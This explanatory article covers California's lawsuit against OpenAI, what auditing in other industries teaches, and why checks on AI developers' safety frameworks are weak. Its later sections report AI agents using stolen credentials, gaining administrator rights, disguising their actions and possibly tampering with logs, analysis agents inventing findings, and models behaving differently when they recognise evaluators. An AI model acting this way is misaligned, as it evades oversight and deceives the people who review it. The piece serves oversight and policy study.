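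The state has not brought a separate claim under SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the civil code's section on public nuisance, and its opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta may have preferred the older laws because he can use them without showing that OpenAI broke the framework it designated under SB 53, or that its conduct created a risk on the scale of 50 deaths. The older laws also have decades of case law behind them.

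The choice has consequences for the penalty. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person a company misled. With a million misled users, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and wants the judge to order changes to its practices, which would probably matter more than the fine.

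Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups filed their own suit under the Unfair Competition Law. It names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites, among other incidents, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The groups could not sue for penalties under SB 53 because only the attorney general can. If the case survives, it would test whether private organisations can enforce safety duties across the industry.

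### What a court could bring out

The state and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has disclosed. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. He wants details of every incident the company knows about. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, his office says the full scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

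A lawsuit gives the state another way to get the records. In discovery, the stage before an American trial, each side must hand over relevant documents and make witnesses available to answer questions under oath. A judge can punish a party that refuses or destroys evidence. For anyone trying to find out whether OpenAI followed its framework, the most useful records would be:

- **The log of incidents.** It should show when staff learned of each of the 80 or more losses of control, and whether tests continued afterwards.
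- **Warnings to executives.** The two employees' reported messages about monitoring, and the replies, would show who knew and when.
- **The Safety Advisory Group's papers.** These could show whether the group judged the safeguards for internal use adequate before staff used the models at scale.
- **The internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke.** Some may be more specific than the published framework.

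OpenAI's voluntary evaluators can see little of this, and Apollo's terms limit what it can publish from its conversations with employees. But a witness under oath doesn't need the company's permission to describe what happened.

The public may still learn less than the state does. Companies often persuade judges to keep commercially sensitive records confidential, and lawyers' advice may be privileged. A settlement could end the case before a trial. Discovery is limited to the claims, so a judge could rule on whether OpenAI created a nuisance without deciding whether it complied with a particular requirement of its framework. Employees who expect lawyers to read their messages may write fewer of them, which would make later reviews harder.

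A settlement or court order could still help with verification if it required OpenAI to give an outside monitor access to its records. The case is a long way from that. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but no court has ruled on them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers across the United States, could take a similar route. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can demand documents from companies and act against deceptive practices, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. It could apply the same reasoning to broken commitments in a safety framework. But its investigations are normally confidential, so the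 public may learn nothing from the inquiry unless the agency brings a case.

### Trust but verify

The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a "trust but verify" law, a phrase from an earlier California report on AI policy. Singer and colleagues argue that policymakers who act before they have enough evidence may entrench rules that don't work, but that people may suffer serious harm if policymakers wait. SB 53 leaves companies to manage their own risks and lets government bodies check their claims. What the state learns can inform later laws.

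California's law is meant to provide for both trust and verification, but its provisions for trust are much more developed. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that the companies write. The attorney general can investigate, but the OpenAI case suggests that a company can answer a subpoena without giving the state information the state considers useful. Singer and colleagues accept that the law should be followed by further measures. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

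The 80 losses of control support the recommendation on incidents. OpenAI disclosed the total to an investigator after a public scandal, but a wider definition of an incident would have required it to report the cases as they occurred. The recommendation on assessment is harder to carry out because the state would need either auditors or its own technical staff. California's new laws on auditors meet part of this need, and a duty to hire auditors, as in Illinois, would meet more of it.

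Several contributors to the report have since moved to organisations with an interest in the outcome. One now works at Anthropic, a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services. The recommendations would mostly give the companies more work, so these moves don't discredit them.

### Do penalties reward vague promises?

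SB 53 punishes a company for departing from a framework it wrote itself, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less. The company could be fined for missing a date it had committed to, but almost never for breaking a promise to test "routinely". Fines might therefore produce frameworks that are easier to comply with and harder to check.

Suppose a company makes 40 specific promises and has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year. It can expect to break two, for a maximum penalty of $2 million. If it rewrites 30 of them so loosely that nobody could prove a breach, it can expect an average of 0.5 enforceable breaches a year, and its expected maximum penalty falls to $500,000. Its compliance appears to improve even though its conduct hasn't changed.

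Privacy policies are a discouraging precedent. Once regulators began to punish companies for breaking them, many wrote policies that reserved the right to do almost anything with people's data.

The simplest reply is that frameworks were becoming vague before the penalties existed. By May 2025, months before SB 53 became law, Anthropic had replaced its three-month testing interval and adopted the word "routinely", for stated reasons unrelated to fines. At $1 million per violation, the penalty is also too small to be a leading developer's main reason for rewriting a framework. But a fine that small is probably also too small to make companies careful, and larger fines would more strongly encourage both care and vagueness.

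SB 53 also gives some protection against empty promises, because a framework must cover the ten subjects and a company that weakens its text has to publish its justification, so watchdogs can object. However, the law mostly requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, which it can do without committing to a number or a date. Singer and colleagues treat the necessary level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make. If the state refused to accept a framework without triggers, deadlines and named decision-makers, a company with a vague framework would be violating the law.

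Companies can also respond as OpenAI and Anthropic have, by writing one document for regulators and a more ambitious one for everything else. Lawyers worried about liability then have less reason to weaken the ambitious promises. But SB 53 does not punish a company for breaking promises found only in the second document. A company that falsely claimed to have kept those promises could still be liable under the ban on misleading statements.

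In principle, Europe's approach deals best with weak commitments, because a company's duty to reduce systemic risk does not shrink when it promises less. The Commission can reject a vague framework as inadequate, but it must then decide what an adequate one looks like. California left that technical judgement to the companies because it did not trust itself to make it. A regulator that judges wrongly could hold every developer to the same mistaken standard.

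A narrower remedy would be for California to impose little or no fine for a minor breach that a company finds and reports promptly, and a much larger fine for one that it conceals. The company would then lose less by making a precise promise and occasionally missing it. It would still have a reason to be vague about its most expensive commitments, such as halting development, because keeping them would cost far more than any fine.

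## What auditing in other industries shows

Banks, nuclear plants and aircraft makers, like AI developers, promise to control dangers that outsiders can't easily see, and governments have argued for decades about who should check that they do. Whether the checks work depends largely on who chooses and pays the checkers, who oversees them, and what happens after a bad finding.

| | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who checks the checker | After a bad finding |
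|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts of US public companies | A committee of the company's board | The company | A public oversight board | The auditor can refuse to approve the accounts |
| Large US banks | The regulator | The banks, through compulsory fees | Congress and inspectors general | Orders, fines, limits on business |
| US nuclear plants (industry reviews) | The industry's own institute | The plants' owners, through dues | Nobody directly; government inspectors check the plants separately | Pressure from other owners, dearer insurance |
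| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, under government rules | Boeing | The aviation regulator | The regulator can withhold approval |
| PIP breast implants | The maker | The maker | National authorities | The maker can lose its certificate |
| Factories in the Gujarat trial | A lottery | A central fund | Engineering colleges | Fines, closure, loss of electricity |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Nobody formally | METR can publish; Anthropic decides what to change |

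### Choosing and paying the auditor

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, of which about $27 million was for consulting and other work besides the audit, so rejecting the accounts would have put both kinds of income at risk. Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents as regulators began investigating the company. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, had collapsed.

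Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, must hire, pay and supervise a public company's auditor. Auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the partner in charge has to change every five years. Managers must assess each year whether the company's controls over its financial reporting work, and at larger companies the auditor gives its own opinion on those controls.

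The auditor's opinion on a company's internal controls is the closest precedent for a compliance review, because it covers how the company works as well as the figures it publishes. Auditors judge those controls against widely accepted criteria, which don't yet exist for AI developers. The rule on who hires the auditor would be easier to copy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's say over who reviews Anthropic's risk reports is a step towards it.

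The White House accord has no equivalent of the rule against consulting. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may do them, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a developer's controls and then assess them. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

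The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, shows what an auditor can miss when it depends on the client for information as well as money. European law let manufacturers choose and pay a private body to certify their quality systems, and PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always with notice, and never inspected the implants or PIP's business records. PIP was filling many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone, which staff hid before inspections. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then PIP had sold implants to perhaps 400,000 women.

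A patient who sued the certifier TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the breast implant maker PIP was not using the approved silicone. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to examine such records or make surprise visits, though they had to act on signs of a problem. EU law now requires an unannounced visit at least once every five years. PIP's fraud was deliberate, and there is no evidence that a leading AI developer has hidden a model from reviewers in this way. But checking records the client didn't select also catches honest mistakes, such as the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

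### The Gujarat trial

Scandals can't show what would have happened under different rules. A randomised trial in Gujarat, a state in western India, comes much closer.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the air and water, and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

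Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 233 factories, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- A lottery assigned each factory its auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
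- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 factories carried on hiring and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these factories, and the auditors didn't know that this might happen. The trial's estimates for that season give roughly these results:

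| Readings within the legal limit | Factory hired the auditor | Lottery chose the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. For suspended particles, such as soot and dust, 73% of the readings by auditors the factories had hired were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the colleges' readings at those factories fell in that range, and 59% were above the limit. Auditors seem to have invented figures that would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good. When auditors were chosen by lottery, the share of their readings in that range fell to 39%, against 14% for the colleges, so the new system reduced false reporting but did not end it.

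Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in 2010. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit at factories the lottery had assigned it than at its other factories. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

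Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories, mostly because of less water pollution. That estimate is imprecise, and it falls to 0.11 if the most extreme readings are capped, though other samples suggest that those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. These factories had the most to lose from an honest audit, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

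Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. They can't say how much each change contributed, because they made all four together, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The regulator was convinced enough to adopt random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and a predetermined fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

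In every other market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Even after the Enron scandal, Congress did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had testified in favour of such a rule.

METR takes no payment from developers, so it risks losing only its access, but a commercial reviewer would be in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old system. Developers could copy the trial by paying into a fund that somebody else runs. If each review cost $1 million, and a second team repeated a fifth of the work for another $200,000 per review, six developers would need to contribute $7.2 million a year. Assigning reviewers at random would still be useful with only three or four qualified reviewers, because no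 developer could pick the most lenient. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI reviewer would.

The comparison fails where compliance is a matter of judgement. A second team can check the first team's figure for the soot in a chimney by measuring it again. But two honest teams could disagree about whether a safety argument is strong or how much AI is speeding up research, so a disagreement would not show that either was lenient. Repeating an audit makes most sense for requirements that leave little to judgement, such as test dates and approvals.

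### Checking the auditor

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audits and publishes the results. Public companies and brokers fund it through fees, and the SEC appoints its members. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar oversight body for AI auditors, a nonprofit whose standards the government would approve.

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm approved the accounts without enough evidence. The accounts may still have been correct. For the four largest firms, known as the Big Four, the shares have been:

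| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with serious deficiencies | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and the 2025 figure comes from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, did much worse, with rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined. The inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so the rate for all audits may well be lower. Even so, inspectors regularly found auditors approving accounts without enough evidence, two decades after Enron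 and in a profession with detailed standards. The first audits of AI developers are unlikely to be better.

The drop to 8% is hard to interpret. Ernst & Young, whose rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of the Big Four's improvement happening by luck alone at about 1 in 14,000, and calculates that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. It suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members, and Canadian Accountant reports cuts of 9% to the board's budget and about 5% to its staff. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings in private, first before the board and then before the SEC.

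The post presents this explanation as speculation. The calculation rules out only luck. Better audits, a different selection of audits or more lenient inspectors would all produce the same figure. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right because the law keeps the drafts and the challenges confidential. A similar body for AI could avoid this problem by publishing how it selected the reviews it inspected and how many findings it dropped after a challenge.

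The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX went wrong partly because the regulator had delegated so much of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf, and by November 2016 it had handed 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. In an internal survey that year, 39% of the Boeing employees who did this work for the FAA reported undue pressure. Boeing had meanwhile increased how far an automatic system called MCAS could move the tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. Faulty readings from a single sensor could trigger MCAS, which repeatedly pushed down the noses of two planes that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

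Delegation has advantages, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA did. AI developers' staff also know their models better than any outsider, and they will probably keep running most tests under safety frameworks. But the FAA decided how much to delegate based on a design that Boeing later changed. An AI reviewer who relies on a developer's tests therefore needs to be told about every significant change made to the model or its safeguards after those tests. The FAA could also ground the planes, as it did for 20 months, while no American regulator has comparable power over AI models.

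### After a bad finding

Anthropic compared METR's team to resident bank examiners, and the two are similar in that both work on site, read internal documents and talk to staff. But a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, and lying to them is a crime. Examiners can demand any record, and the regulator can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and its only power is to publish what it finds. METR's arrangement is better for the public in one respect, because bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

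Even examiners with these powers miss things. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion on derivatives while about 65 examiners from a single agency worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the agency had tolerated reports that left out the trading unit's results and had not investigated when the unit repeatedly broke its own risk limits. In other cases examiners found the problems but couldn't get the bank to act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks.

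These cases support Jacob Krell's criticism of the comparison. In Global Security Mag, he also points out that banks get rotating staff, and argues that Anthropic should add embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. Rotation matters because people who work alongside a company's staff for years may start to adopt their views. METR would find rotation hard to arrange because it has few people with the right knowledge.

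The US nuclear industry shows how an inspection body without legal powers can change behaviour. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the plants' owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, it sends a team that includes staff from other plants to inspect each plant and score it from 1 (best) to 5. The scores are confidential, but chief executives learn one another's at a private annual meeting, and a poor score raises a plant's insurance costs. A serious accident at any plant would damage the whole industry, so executives also have reason to put pressure on the worst performer.

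In 1987 the government shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, had criticised the plant for years but had not got senior management to act before the government stepped in. INPO then told the company that senior management was to blame, and the chairman and the president left in early 1988. INPO's reviews also failed to prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid.

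AI developers could share confidential scores in the same way, and an accident at one would probably bring stricter rules for all. But American power companies mostly served their own regions and did not compete for customers, so an owner lost little by letting another company's engineers inspect its plants. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly, and reviewers from one would see the other's valuable secrets. AI developers also have no insurer that charges more for a bad score and no regulator that can shut them down, so a confidential score might have little effect.

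### Looking for what nobody declared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors traditionally compared a country's accounts with what they could count, weigh and seal. For each site they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

and investigate if the result is too large to be a measurement error. This works well for material that the country has declared. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme, partly at a site that the IAEA visited regularly.

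The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment, and must usually let inspectors into other places at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths to pick up microscopic particles of uranium. In 2003 such samples revealed enriched uranium in Iran that the country had not declared. If a country has not accepted the protocol, the agency concludes at most that *declared* material remained in peaceful use. It extends that conclusion to all of a country's nuclear material only after the wider checks.

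A reviewer of an AI developer could account for computing power in a similar way. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If declared training, customer use and maintenance add up to 69 million, the reviewer should ask about the other 3 million, the equivalent of about 4,200 chips running all month. Those chips could have been idle or used for an untested model. Reviewers could also follow the IAEA's wording by stating whether they looked only at the models on the company's list.

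Undeclared training is harder to find than undeclared uranium. A developer can rent chips from a cloud company on another continent, which leaves no physical trace at its offices, although there should be billing records. Copying model weights uses up no material, so the kind of accounting used to track uranium would not reveal an undeclared copy. The IAEA also inspects under treaties, while a reviewer of a safety framework can look only where the contract allows.

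### Why AI is harder to audit

Accountants can disagree about a set of accounts, but they follow the same rules. The PCAOB can call an audit deficient because auditing standards specify what evidence the auditor needed. Nobody has settled how much evidence is enough to conclude that a model won't help someone make a biological weapon, so an AI auditor could do poor work without clearly breaking a rule. Developing standards from the results of early audits would take several years and require the first auditors to be candid about their methods.

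The PCAOB can inspect only a sample of audits, but there are so few leading AI developers that an equivalent body could examine the review of every one each year. However, a trial like the one in Gujarat would produce little useful evidence with only six companies. Punishing an auditor is also difficult in a small market. Andersen's collapse left companies with four large audit firms instead of five, and regulators have worried ever since about losing another. If METR lost its accreditation, Anthropic would have no evaluators left in its top tier.

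AI also changes faster than what auditors usually examine. A company's financial year ends on a fixed date, and an aircraft can fly for decades on much the same certificate, but an annual audit of an AI developer could describe models that the company had already replaced. Desai cites a new service, run by an accountants' association and an AI certification company, that retests AI agents every quarter. This schedule is better suited to the speed of change, but the service covers individual products and not a developer's internal decisions.

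Training enough auditors may take longest. Gujarat had 42 working audit firms when the trial began, each with qualified chemists, biologists and engineers. AI has a handful of comparable organisations, and listing qualified people on a state register doesn't train more of them. Many of those who understand frontier models best work for the developers or did until recently. Sarbanes-Oxley bars a firm from auditing a company for a year if one of the company's senior finance executives recently worked on its audit for that firm. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions between developers and auditors. In a field this small, a long waiting period would exclude some of the people most able to spot a bad test, but a short one would let them judge the work of recent colleagues.

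## Why checks on internal processes remain weak

Outsiders can verify what goes on inside a company. Financial auditors do it every year at large American companies, when they give an opinion on the controls over financial reporting. Many of those controls depend on judgement. For example, a manager may have to estimate how much customers owe but will never pay. The auditor can check which data the manager used, who reviewed the figure, and how close last year's estimate came to the amount that went unpaid.

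A reviewer could check a developer's forecasts of when its models will reach a capability threshold in much the same way. But financial auditors have help that AI reviewers lack. Outside bodies write the accounting rules, the law requires companies to keep records, and banks will confirm the balances a company reports. Governments and AI developers could create similar arrangements.

The claim is closer to the truth for judgements about catastrophic risk, because events rarely prove them wrong. A year without a catastrophe is 99% likely if the annual risk is 1%, and 99.9% likely if it is 0.1%, so such a year is very weak evidence about which estimate was right.

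Seven obstacles explain most of the weakness. Better arrangements would remove some of them, but others come with the task.

### The company can change the criteria

In early February 2026, Anthropic was struggling to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its entry-level researcher threshold. Crossing it would have obliged the company to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. According to GovAI, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one later that month and dropped its commitment to write the case. A later compliance review would find no breach, because Anthropic removed the requirement before it had to meet it.

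Anthropic's change does not prove bad faith. The company published it, and GovAI thinks openly revising a commitment is better than keeping one the company won't follow. But readers have reason to be wary when a compliance report judges a whole year against the latest version of the framework, or when a company loosens a rule shortly before it would have applied.

A notice period for changes that weaken a commitment would help. If such changes took effect only after, say, 90 days, any duty triggered in the meantime would still apply. But the company could still write a weak rule from the start, and 90 days is a long time to keep a bad rule in a field that changes this fast. Standards written by outsiders would go further, but nobody yet knows enough to write a good threshold for automated research.

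### Decisions leave few records

Staff may decide in meetings and calls whether a model has crossed a threshold, then write a document that records their conclusion but not their doubts. Outside reviews can have the same problem. METR received some of the non-public evidence for its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report verbally, so a second reviewer could not simply look it up.

More documents won't necessarily help auditors. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he says.

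A report's check on internal processes is probably weak if it cites an approval memo and "discussions with staff" but no drafts, objections or earlier forecasts. Companies could require decision-makers to record, when they make a decision, what evidence they have, who disagrees and what would change their minds. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have both governance records and staff interviews, which would let them compare the two.

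Staff may still keep their frank conversations off the record. Better record-keeping would remove much of this obstacle, but no company can write down every conversation. Interviews can partly make up for the gaps, but auditors' long contact with staff can compromise their independence. Chiodo describes embedded auditors who get a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and end up having to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

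### The company selects the logs

A reviewer who samples correctly can still miss whatever the company did not log or hand over. METR ran into this problem when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of its agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the unauthorised message board.

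METR then tested whether the transcripts were complete. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If a report gives the size of a sample but doesn't explain who drew up the list it came from, or whether anyone tested that list for completeness, the result warrants caution.

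Reviewers can write their own searches and compare the results with a second record, as METR did. But OpenAI supplied both records, and the agents under investigation could tamper with them. More than 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately disguised, though METR found only small experiments of this kind. OpenAI reported that agents had gained administrator rights over a system behind the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI collected the board's contents. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

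In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. Tamper-evident logs would make it much harder to select or alter records, but they can't reveal work on a machine that isn't connected to them.

### A promise to delay is cheap until it applies

A promise to delay a release requires no sacrifice until a model is ready before its safeguards are, so a company's good record up to that point is poor evidence of what it will do then.

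The history of Anthropic's pause commitment is discouraging. GovAI says the original framework allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the framework's thresholds without equivalent protections. The third dropped the commitment. GovAI argues that keeping the commitment and relying on the exception would have been worse, because Anthropic would have had a reason to claim that its model added little risk.

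Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after this year's incidents. But the public already knew about those incidents by then, so the slowdowns don't show how either company would respond to a bad result that only its staff had seen.

A report is misleading if it counts a commitment to delay as "met" when nothing triggered it. The reviewer can instead check whether the company is prepared to keep the commitment. Relevant evidence includes whether a failed test has ever moved a launch date, even by a few days, whether customer contracts penalise late releases, and whether the executives who would order a delay earn bonuses for launching on time. GovAI also suggests requiring board approval to release any model above a certain level of capability. None of these checks can prove that a company would accept a delay that cost it billions,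 and better arrangements for reviewers would not change that.

### Reviewers cannot read everything

METR's dataset for the Hugging Face investigation contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. If the average were 2 million tokens, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years, to read them all.

METR delegated the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Where an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code, a third analysis agent described this without making clear that it was malicious. METR had another agent look again, and that agent suggested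 that the original account might have been too harsh. METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had lied.

Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the investigation, wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. But METR thought the investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI.

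It helps readers to know how much of the material a person read and how often the AI tools made mistakes. A reviewer could measure how often the tools miss violations by planting known ones in copies of the records. If the tools found 45 out of 50, they would probably miss about one in ten violations of that kind. But the test would not show how well they detect kinds of violations that nobody thought to plant.

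Larger teams would help too. Jacob Krell, in Global Security Mag, compares the work to security audits of large organisations, where two auditors make real discoveries in the areas they have time to reach and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Money may not be the main constraint, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and such people are scarce. Team sizes could change, but the amount to check will keep growing as AI does more of the work.

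### Models may recognise a test

A developer can run every test its framework requires and still get results that don't show how the model behaves in ordinary use. In August, Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be talking to. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers to employees of AI companies, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer models no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

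A conclusion that rests only on test results, with no evidence from everyday use, is a warning sign. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this can't reveal new problems before they happen. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," he says. This problem would remain even if a company gave reviewers everything they asked for.

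### The public cannot see the evidence

When a reviewer can't publish the evidence, the public has to trust the reviewer instead of the company. This is better if the reviewer is more independent, but outsiders still can't check the reasoning. In its study of Anthropic's research speed, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR also had trouble describing some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

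The terms of a review can matter even when the company doesn't use its powers. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review. To Anthropic's credit, it made no redactions, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions while it reviewed their text. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have learned about it.

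Reviewers also have a reason to keep developers willing to invite them back. In the Hugging Face report, METR acknowledged that it had been aware of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This awareness affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though METR stood by its conclusions. Few reviewers would admit this, and readers can't tell which sentences it changed.

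A good report discloses who could veto it or cut material from it, and which conclusions depend on undisclosed evidence. A second reviewer with the same access could test the first one's interpretation, and a regulator could receive the full text. But each extra reader is another target for thieves. Attackers stole an API key from METR earlier this year and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Law or contract could settle who decides what to redact, but some evidence would have to stay secret under any arrangement.

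| Obstacle | Origin | Sign in a report | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company sets the criteria | Mostly present arrangements | One verdict for the year, based on the latest text | Notice before a rule weakens; outside standards | Weak rules from the start; unsettled science |
| Decisions leave few records | Mostly present arrangements | An approval memo without drafts or objections | Notes made at the time, compared with interviews | Conversations that move elsewhere; reviewers who befriend staff |
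| The company selects the logs | Present arrangements | No explanation of where the sample came from | The reviewer's own search and a second record | Unlogged work; tampering |
| A promise to delay has not come due | Inherent | "Met", although nothing triggered it | Checks on small delays, contracts and bonuses | Conduct when a delay costs billions |
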